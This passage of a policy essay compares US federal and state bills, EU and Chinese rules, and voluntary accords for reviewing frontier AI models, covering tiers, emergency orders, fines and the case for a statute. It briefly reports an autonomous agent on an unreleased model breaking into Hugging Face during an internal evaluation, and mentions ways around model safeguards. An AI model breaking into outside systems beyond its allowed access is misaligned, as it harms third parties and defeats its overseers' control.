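| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model at or before release; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Also had over $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past 36 months | Follow a published safety framework; hire an independent auditor every year; register; report on risks from internal use every three months |
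| Very large frontier developer | Also had over $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development in the past 36 months | Hire a licensed verification organisation, which must report at least every six months |

The commentary *congress moves at tech pace the frontier act* puts about five companies in the top tier. The bill only partly closes the Ilya loophole, though the commentary credits it with doing so because the bottom tier has no revenue test. The large tier requires both the spending and the revenue, so a company that had spent $5 billion without earning anything would stay in the bottom tier. If it never released its model, it would only have to report incidents.

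The annual auditor checks whether the company followed its own framework, as in Illinois, while the verification organisation judges whether the framework and safeguards are adequate. Under the bill, they are adequate if they make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. HHS applied a similar test under P3CO before paying for an experiment. Under the bill, an organisation hired by the developer would apply the test, possibly while the developer was already using the model.

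### A licence for the verifiers

The bill would bar a large developer from developing, releasing or operating a frontier model unless it filed a disclosure statement with a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and paid a fee. The statement would contain little more than the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts. This would be a registration requirement rather than a licence, since the bill would not empower the Under Secretary to reject a truthful statement on the grounds that the model seemed dangerous.

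The U.S. House of Representatives bill does require verification organisations to have a licence. An applicant would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan for assessing developers. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence if models the organisation had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had reported the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. This would give verifiers a reason to be strict, which they may need because the developers they assess would hire them. The bill would also protect verifiers from most lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they had assessed.

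A developer would have 14 days after receiving a report to describe how it would respond to the recommendations. The verifier would then have a week to give its opinion on whether the response was adequate, and the developer would have to send the findings and that opinion to the Commerce Department within 30 days of the report. The text does not directly require the developer to carry out the recommendations, although the department could address this in its regulations. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce.

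### Emergency orders

The Secretary could then order the company to suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. Unlike most of the EU's rules, this power could apply to a model that no customer had used.

The process would have to begin with a provisional order, based on a preliminary judgement that the risk was imminent. The developer would normally receive notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary could skip this step if the danger was too urgent. The order would take effect when the developer received it and last at most 45 days. The developer would have 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request. The Secretary would have to show adequate evidence for the order but could choose the hearing officer.

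To keep the restrictions in place, the Secretary would have to issue a final order, with a written explanation of the facts and reasons, before the provisional one lapsed. A final order would last 90 days. The Secretary could renew it any number of times, but would need to make a new finding each time, based on the facts at that point.

Courts could not review a provisional order, except on constitutional claims, until the Secretary had issued a final one, so a company could be suspended for 45 days before a court could hear its other claims. The company could then challenge the final order in the federal district court in Washington, which could overturn it if it was arbitrary or unlawful. The order would stay in force during the lawsuit unless the court decided otherwise.

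Unless the Secretary decided otherwise, an order would also cover modified versions of the model and new models trained largely on the original's outputs, so a developer could not get around it by slightly changing the model.

The power depends on the bill's definition of catastrophic risk, which, like the similar definition in California's SB 53, excludes "lawful activity of the Federal Government". If the military lawfully used a model in a way that might kill many people, that use would not by itself justify an emergency order, and the developer's reviewers would not have to consider it. The bill would not settle the kind of dispute that Anthropic had with the Pentagon over autonomous weapons. The EU's AI Act leaves out military and national security uses altogether.

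The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes the emergency power as the only way any federal official could restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. The text explicitly includes the president. But officials could still act for other reasons, so the bill would probably not have stopped the Pentagon from designating Anthropic a supply chain risk.

### The rewrite

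The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* traces the bill to a June discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, which also covered workforce training and international standards. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party and shows the bill pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a package that could reach the House floor in December. There is no sign that the hearing took place. Like the Risky Research Review Act, the bill will expire in early January unless Congress passes it first.

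As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new substantive duties on AI developers for outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risks. Trahan's summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. On 19 November she published an outline of a different approach, under which federal law would displace only weaker state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported ten days later that she had not released the full text.

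Trahan's outline would also let federal officials order a developer to correct inadequate safeguards, which would address the weakness in the verification process. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the new version would add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. With Democrats about to control both chambers, she needs Republican votes less than she did in July, but President Trump could still veto the bill.

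### Other bills in Congress

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The bill would require developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy, and would bar them from releasing a model if they did not. Release would depend more on taking part and supplying what officials asked for than on passing a particular test. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported in September 2026 that the two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill. No vote seems to have followed.

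The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would involve federal officials before every release, while the FRONTIER Act would leave routine assessment to private organisations and involve the Secretary mainly when something looked dangerous. Anthropic's draft legislation would give the executive branch less power to act alone, because the government would need a court order to block a model. A developer would not have to stop until a judge had ruled, but this would slow the government's response in an emergency. Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer would have to stop first and could go to court later.

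The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, would give a similar emergency power to the Department of Homeland Security. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. Companies would have to keep the ability to shut down their systems and report covered incidents within 15 days, and the department could then order a slowdown or shutdown. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill would cover systems that cost more than $100 million to train at American cloud computing prices and earned an operator at least $500 million in the previous year from offering them to others.

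Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, has proposed something closer to a true licence for developers. Her National AI Charter Act framework would require AI companies to hold a federal charter and renew it every ten years. Companies worth at least $1 billion would need Congress's approval. High-risk systems would also be tested in isolated government facilities before release.

### A model that never leaves the company

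Suppose an American company finishes training a model with 3 × 10^26 operations in December 2026. From January to June 2027 its engineers use the model to write software and run experiments, and nobody outside the company has access to it. The company earned $20 billion last year and has spent $25 billion on AI development over three years, all of it from investors and customers. It has no federal grants or contracts.

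Its model is at three times the American threshold and thirty times the European one. Funding conditions and procurement terms do not apply. The table shows what each of the other regimes would require during the six months, treating the federal bills as if they were fully in force.

| Regime | What must someone review? | Who reviews it? | When? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California, SB 53 | Catastrophic risks from internal use | The company | Before extensive internal use, under its framework, with summaries to the state about every three months |
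| New York, RAISE Act | Largely the same as in California | The company | Largely the same, with reports to New York's new office |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Compliance with the state's safeguards | An independent auditor | Annually from 2028, so not in these six months |
| EU AI Act | Nothing, if the use is purely internal | Nobody | Not until the company prepares to put the model on the market |
| China's ethics rules, for a company there | The project's ethical risks, if the work is sensitive | The company's own committee, plus outside experts for listed projects | Before work starts, with follow-up at least every 12 months, or every 6 for listed projects |
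| FRONTIER Act | Risks from internal use, and whether the safeguards are adequate | The company, an auditor and a licensed verifier | Two quarterly reports and at least one verifier's report, plus the annual audit |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Probably nothing until release, though officials could ask for information | The Department of Energy | Before release |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Nothing, because the company does not offer the system to others | Nobody | Not applicable |

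None of these regimes requires the company to get a government official's approval before its engineers start using the model. China's second review comes closest, but only for projects on the list. The FRONTIER Act would bring in outsiders earliest, though a verifier that reports every six months might finish its first report just as the company is ready to release the model. The Under Secretary could ask for an assessment sooner.

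Review also depends on the company's revenue. If it had spent the same $25 billion but had no revenue, SB 53 would not require a framework or quarterly summaries, the FRONTIER Act would not require an audit or a verifier, and the model would get almost no review.

### If the internal model causes an incident

AI models can cause harm before they are released. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The breach began during an internal evaluation and involved an unreleased model, according to a Roll Call report relayed by Broadband Breakfast.

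Lieu and Moran introduced their bill two days later, but it might not have covered the breach. It covers only systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents that happen during "red-teaming or other structured testing". SB 53 requires reports on internal models too, but it counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, and this breach apparently caused neither. The FRONTIER Act has no such condition, so if the breach counted as a loss of control, OpenAI would have had to report it within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened.

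Even then, the bill would work mainly after the fact. A verifier with access to the developer's records might have noticed that the test environment was not secure, but the developer would not have needed anyone's permission to run the test.

### How the fines compare with revenue

Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, which is about $90 million a day, or $32.6 billion a year at that rate. The table compares the maximum fines with those figures, except for the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, which sets a minimum.

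| Rule | Fine | Compared with Anthropic's revenue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53 | Up to $1 million per violation | 16 minutes |
| RAISE Act, repeat violation | Up to $3 million | 48 minutes |
| FRONTIER Act, failure to register | $10,000 a day | 0.01% of daily revenue |
| FRONTIER Act, most other violations | Up to $1 million a day for each violation | 1.1% of daily revenue |
| FRONTIER Act, breaking an emergency order | Up to $10 million a day for each violation | 11% of daily revenue |
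| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | At least $1 million a day | At least 1.1% of daily revenue |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Up to $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an emergency order | 2.2% or 22% of daily revenue |
| EU AI Act | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is higher | About $980 million, or 11 days |

The EU's maximum depends on turnover in the previous financial year, so the figure for a fast-growing company like Anthropic would be lower in practice. A company can also commit several violations at once, and the FRONTIER Act's fine is daily. A single violation that lasted a year could cost $365 million, about 1.1% of Anthropic's annual revenue at this rate. The same fine could bankrupt a small developer with no sales. SB 53 avoids that problem by fining only large developers, but this means its duties for smaller ones carry no fine.

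Fines of this size are unlikely to worry a large company much. A developer that earned $90 million a day, half of it from one model, would lose $45 million a day by withdrawing that model, and might prefer to pay $10 million a day for breaking an emergency order. The FRONTIER Act therefore has two further sanctions. A court would have to issue an injunction if the government showed that a company had broken an order or was about to, and anyone who wilfully broke one could go to prison for up to ten years.

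## Does review of frontier AI need a statute?

The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders and prison terms will matter only if Congress passes the bill or something like it. The case for doing so has five premises:

1. Private companies pay for most frontier AI work.
2. Funding conditions and contract terms bind only those who accept them.
3. The government offers these companies too little to make them accept a review they would otherwise refuse.
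4. A statute binds whoever does the work.
5. Congress can pass a workable statute, and officials can staff and enforce it, in time to matter.

Conclusion: binding review of frontier AI needs a statute.

If the first four premises are true and the fifth is false, binding review still needs a statute, but a useful one is unlikely, and weaker kinds of review may be the best available. The argument also assumes that review should be binding. Someone who thinks companies' promises are good enough could accept all five premises and still see no need for a statute.

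### What the government can offer

Premise 1 is hard to dispute as a claim about research spending, but public support also comes through the tax system. Since 2025, companies can again deduct the full cost of equipment such as servers in the year they buy it. At the 21% corporate rate, a profitable company that buys $100 billion of servers pays $21 billion less tax that year. If it had to spread the deduction evenly over five years, it would save only $4.2 billion in the first. Because the difference is mostly in timing, it works like an interest-free loan of $16.8 billion, far more than any AI company gets from federal contracts.

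Congress could make that tax break depend on a safety review. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, has already proposed tying data centres' tax benefits to efficiency and sustainability standards, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Such a condition would cover a company with no grants or contracts, but it would have less effect on a developer that makes no profit or rents its computers. It would still need a statute, because Congress would have to write it into tax law, though a company could avoid the review by declining the tax break.

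An objection to premise 2 is that conditions can affect people who never accepted them. An institution-wide condition already covers work the government did not pay for. Agencies could also reach developers through their suppliers. Many developers rent computing power from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which all sell to the government. An agency could refuse to buy cloud services from any company that rented out enough computing power to train a frontier model without checking that the customer had undergone a review. A developer that had never dealt with the government might then struggle to find a supplier. But a developer with its own data centres could ignore the rule, and a court might think the rule went too far beyond what the government was buying, as three appeals courts did with President Biden's vaccine requirement.

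Courts could also hold companies to standards they never signed up to. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) notes that voluntary commitments can come to define reasonable care. If an AI system caused a disaster, victims could argue that its developer should have hired an outside auditor, as its competitors had. The threat of such a lawsuit might make a careless company more cautious, but a court would act only after the harm, so liability is no substitute for review.

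Developers already let the government test their models without being paid for it, which at first seems to count against premise 3. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. It had made similar agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, and has since renegotiated them. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 completed evaluations, including some of models that had not been released. Developers often give the testers versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, which shows what a model could do if someone got past them.

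These agreements do not let CAISI stop a release, though. NIST says they are partly for "driving voluntary product improvements". In 2025 CAISI's testers found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user, and OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. Any developer would welcome that kind of help, but there is no public example of a company giving up a profitable release because CAISI asked it to. The agreements are therefore little evidence of whether companies would accept a review that cost them money. Anthropic gave up a Pentagon contract over a demand it strongly opposed.

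### Using statutes that already exist

Companies do obey orders backed by a statute. Fortune (2026) reports that on 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone that night. Officials were reportedly worried about a way of getting around the models' safeguards, a problem Anthropic considered narrow.

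The government did not publish the order or its legal basis. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), the most likely basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company that it needs a licence for activities that may help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order the first known use of export controls of this kind.

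An old statute bound a privately funded developer within hours, but that doesn't show that Congress has done enough. Commerce had no public standard for deciding when a model was too dangerous, and it acted only after the release and, as far as is known, without first giving Anthropic a hearing. Just Security warns that without broader safety rules, Commerce may have only one-off private orders like this one. Anthropic said at the time that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

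In an October 2023 executive order, President Biden used the Defense Production Act to require developers of the largest models to report their training plans and safety test results to the government. President Trump rescinded the order on his first day in office in 2025. A president can therefore sometimes use an old statute to impose a binding duty, but the next president can remove it just as quickly.

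### What a statute can miss

Premise 4 is true only of work that the statute covers. The EU exempts most research before a model goes on the market, and the FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out lawful federal activity. Congress could write a law without these exemptions, but the military would resist losing its exemption, and much of its work is secret. For government projects, officials can often do more through contracts and internal orders than through a statute. On 5 June 2026 Trump signed a memorandum directing national security agencies to make sure the AI systems they adopt are reliable and controllable, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He did not need Congress for that, but it means the government is checking itself.

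An American developer might also try to avoid a statute by training its model on computers in another country. Lau and colleagues report that on 16 November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule against a similar arrangement, in which Chinese developers rent restricted American chips through overseas data centres. But Congress can regulate what American companies do overseas and, as the EU does in its own market, cover any company that sells in the United States. To escape a statute that did both, the developer would have to leave the United States and give up its American customers. The company behind the herpes vaccine trial had much less to lose by going to St Kitts. No American statute would cover a foreign company that used its model only at home, so only that company's own government could require a review.

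Thresholds for training computation may be the biggest problem. Researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If that continued, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train in January 2027 could be matched two years later with an eighth as many, 1.25 × 10^25. A smaller developer could then build a model as dangerous as those the law was written for, and the law would not cover it.

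Congress could let an agency lower the threshold as training becomes more efficient, and could set separate thresholds for especially risky models. Biden's order set a threshold of 10^23 operations, a thousandth of its general threshold, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. But lower thresholds would cover more small companies and university teams, so an agency would probably want to ask them for a short report first and require a full review only if the report looked worrying.

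### Passing and enforcing a law in time

Congress can move quickly after a disaster. It passed the select agent law less than nine months after the first anthrax letters were mailed in 2001. Without a disaster, legislation often takes years. The British embryo statute came six years after the Warnock committee's report. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations. The Commission could not fine the developers of those models until August 2026. In the US Senate, John Thune and Amy Klobuchar introduced an AI safety bill in November 2023 and were still revising it in September 2026, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*. States can be faster. California's governor vetoed one frontier AI bill in September 2024 and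 signed another a year later.

The next Congress may be more willing to act. Crowell & Moring cite an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their choice for Congress in November. Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. If they all voted for a bill, they would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. If Trump vetoed it, they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override him. He might not veto every bill, but in September he called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax". Democrats also disagree among themselves, and Lau and colleagues relay a Semafor report that some of the party's incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special AI panel to protect their own jurisdiction.

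The administration has opposed state bills too. In February the White House told the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had passed a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate. Its Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, plans to try again.

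Developers could also challenge a federal law in court, most likely on free-speech grounds, and a judge might suspend it during the case. Congress could reduce this risk by regulating training and testing, keeping any rules about publication separate, and specifying that the rest of the law stays in force if a court strikes down one part.

Finding enough experts may be manageable because few reports would be needed. If the top tier of the FRONTIER Act covered about five companies and each needed a verifier's report every six months, verifiers would produce about ten reports a year, though each would take much more work than a British embryo application. Ropes & Gray (2026) point out that Trump's June order on AI security, though formally voluntary, creates lasting arrangements, including classified tests run by the National Security Agency. A later statute could use the same tests and staff.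 But the Congressional Research Service notes that the order relies on existing budgets and leaves it unclear who will pay for some of the work.

An administration can also decline to enforce a law. In 2024 Congress required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or face a US ban, and the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law in January 2025. Trump then told the Justice Department not to enforce it and repeatedly extended the deadline until a deal closed a year later. Courts rarely force the government to bring a case. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that judges generally cannot review an agency's decision not to take enforcement action.

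Congress could let states enforce the federal law as well, or leave state laws in place. A strong argument against the preemption clause in the original FRONTIER Act is that if it blocked state rules and a later Commerce Secretary ignored the federal ones, developers would face very little enforcement.

Premise 5 is therefore the weakest of the five. Congress could pass a statute in the next two years, but that is far from certain, and the statute's enforcement may depend on who is president. Delays in Congress affect state laws less, though the ones passed so far have small fines.

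### Are voluntary commitments enough?

Companies can make promises much faster than Congress can legislate, and those promises can cover things that most current laws leave out. In July 2023, seven companies promised the Biden administration to have their models tested inside and outside the company before release. Apple joined a year later (White House, 2024).

Trump's order of 2 June 2026 also relies on voluntary participation. Developers can give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. An earlier draft proposed 90 days of mandatory testing, according to The Next Web. The signed order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), states that nothing in the section on this framework authorises a mandatory licensing or preclearance requirement. Officials choose the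 models by their hacking abilities, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would probably not qualify. The Congressional Research Service warns of other gaps if major developers decline to take part or 30 days is too short to find the risks.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence came on 29 September. Trump signed it with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and Nvidia. Arnold & Porter list four layers of oversight:

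- controls that monitor what models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and use;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them too;
- an independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports and makes sure someone fixes the problems.

The accord covers training, so a company that kept its promises would review models long before any customer used them. But the outside auditor would mainly check whether the company's controls work as intended, not whether they are good enough. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the government does not appoint the auditors or set a common testing method. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, did not sign the accord. Only the six signatories have made these promises, although they wrote that every company training and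 deploying frontier models should follow the same steps.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is not a law and that the companies signed it voluntarily. Officials met the companies on 3 December to set some deadlines, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists. The companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December. They committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 and will "aim" to have a board committee meet by then. The auditors could therefore start work a month before there are standards to check against. Still, anyone can see whether the companies meet these deadlines, so the accord is easier to test than a general promise to be careful.

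Some promises do have legal consequences. Arnold & Porter say a company that breaks a public commitment could face a deceptive-practices case, or action by the Securities and Exchange Commission if it misled investors. California's law requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks. These rules punish companies for breaking their commitments but usually do not stop them from changing those commitments.

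Anthropic did that in February 2026. Since 2023 it had promised to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up, but the new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, effective on 24 February, dropped that promise. The company would now consider delaying only if, among other things, it had a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that the world could end up less safe if a careful developer stopped alone while others carried on with weaker safeguards. It also said that one company would find it very hard to achieve some of the protections needed at higher levels of risk without help from the industry or governments, and that governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped.

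Anthropic's reasoning is plausible, but it is also a good argument for a statute. If a company that stops loses ground to companies that don't, a rule that applies to all of them would remove much of the problem, at least within one country. A promise is least reliable when keeping it would be expensive, which is also when a review matters most. Voluntary commitments are useful while there is no law, and companies that want to be careful may do more than a law would require, but these commitments are not enough for a company that does not want to be reviewed.

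### Supporters and opponents of a federal law

Some of the companies that a statute would bind have asked for one. Anthropic has drafted its own legislation, and OpenAI called for mandatory national rules in September. Around the same time, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging developers to increase AI's abilities more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk agreed.

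In a statement in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), Representative Jay Obernolte presents the FRONTIER Act as a way to protect Americans from catastrophic risk while giving developers "clear rules of the road". PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that Warner and two other Democrats have introduced a bill on AI risk management and security. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further, banning the release of superintelligent AI and pausing advanced development until a new federal agency exists. Some business leaders also want a law. Lau and colleagues report that the Leadership Now Project has called for mandatory incident reporting and a government power to halt dangerous deployments.

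Opponents mainly worry about competitiveness. In his June order, Trump wrote that the United States leads in AI partly "because we refuse to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". When the White House released the accord, Vice President JD Vance spoke in favor of working with companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). A developer that released a major model every four months and had to wait 30 days each time would lose up to a quarter of each cycle, while a foreign competitor might not. The loss would be much smaller if the review ran alongside the company's own final tests, and the FRONTIER Act does not require official approval before an ordinary release. Chinese developers also have to follow rules on ethics review, though usually only their own committees do the reviewing.

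Critics also worry that regulation would entrench the largest companies. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of seeking regulatory capture through fear-mongering and harming start-ups by encouraging state regulation. Some fixed costs do weigh more on small companies. If audits and paperwork cost $10 million a year, that would be about 0.03% of Anthropic's revenue at its rate in the first half of 2026, but a fifth of the revenue of a company that earned $50 million. But to enter the FRONTIER Act's second tier, the smaller company must also have spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years, or about $333 million a year, so the cost would be about 3% of its AI spending. This seems unlikely to decide whether such a company survives. The objection would be much stronger against a licence that every start-up needed.

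Trump made almost the opposite accusation in September, when he asked why the leaders of an industry would call for regulation that could drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". They may want protection from competitors or may be sincerely worried, and their request for a law doesn't show which. Legislators can judge a bill by what it requires, and a rule that applies only to the largest companies is a poor way to keep small ones out.

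Much of the industry's effort goes into limiting state laws. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, wants one national standard and argues that inconsistent rules cost small businesses most (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The association's chief economist estimated that federal preemption would save the government about $600 billion through 2035, but Broadband Breakfast points out that about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue, which depends on the association's assumption that AI would be adopted faster. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, so it is of little use for judging the cost of reviewing a handful of frontier developers.

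Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, thinks Congress should match the strongest state protections. Fiefia would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, and matters such as fraud and children's safety to the states. He opposed a House proposal to block state AI laws for three years, saying, "Three years is a lifetime in AI." Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the proposal did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

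Others prefer funding and contract terms because officials can revise them quickly. GSA, the government's purchasing agency, took about seven months to go from a first draft of its AI clause to a final version in force. Congress would struggle to update a statute that fast, and a law that specified today's tests might soon require tests that are no longer useful. But officials can also weaken funding and contract terms just as quickly.

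### Combining a statute with conditions

Congress could set a minimum by statute for every frontier developer and let agencies add stricter conditions for projects that the government funds, buys or runs. American animal research already works a little like this. The Animal Welfare Act sets a minimum, and NIH adds its own rules for universities that take its money.

That example also shows what can go wrong, because the Act leaves out laboratory mice. An AI statute would need, at a minimum, to require companies to tell the government about large training runs, have outsiders review a model before staff use it widely, and obey orders to stop, since these duties cannot safely depend on whether a company wants public money. The specific tests could go in agency rules or contract terms, which are easier to change.

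The table compares this design with the alternatives.

| Design | Company that takes no public money | Company that sells to the government | Government-run project | If an administration loses interest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Voluntary commitments | Only if it volunteers | Only if it volunteers | Only if officials choose review | Companies can drop their promises |
| Conditions and contract terms | Not covered | Usually covers what the government buys | Yes, if officials include review | Officials can leave the terms out of new agreements |
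| Same statute for everyone | Yes | Yes | Only if Congress includes it | The law remains, but officials may not enforce it |
| Statutory minimum with stricter conditions | The minimum | The minimum and the stricter terms | Stricter terms, and the minimum if Congress includes it | The minimum remains, and states can enforce it if Congress lets them |

Stricter terms could drive developers away from government work. If a new model would bring a company an extra $10 million a day, and an agency's terms would delay its release by two weeks, the delay would cost the company $140 million. The company would probably turn down a contract worth $100 million a year on those terms. An agency could avoid this by applying the extra review only to the version it is buying and letting the general release go ahead under the statutory minimum. The terms can be much stricter for a project that the government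 runs itself, because there is no other customer to hold up.

Representative Lori Trahan's outline for rewriting the FRONTIER Act would set a federal minimum and allow stronger state laws. Broadband Breakfast asks who would decide whether a state law is "more protective". A state might, for example, require faster incident reports but weaker audits. Congress could have courts compare each duty separately, so that the state's faster reporting rule would stand and the stronger federal audit rule would replace the state's. Companies would still have to follow different rules in different states, but that seems acceptable if it lets states enforce the rules when the federal government won't.

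Legislators could also start from the accord. Its signatories wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. A law requiring the four layers would demand little of the six companies beyond what they have already promised, and would also bind developers that have made no such promises. Congress would need to add what the accord lacks, mainly a judgement on whether the safeguards are good enough and a power to stop a dangerous project.

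Agencies do not have to wait for that. Once the signatories have their standards in place at the end of January, GSA could require the four layers from companies that sell it frontier models. A seller that falsely claimed to have hired an auditor could face a False Claims Act case. The requirement would add legal force to promises that several of the government's suppliers have already made, and give Congress some evidence of how well the reviews work before it imposes them on everyone else.
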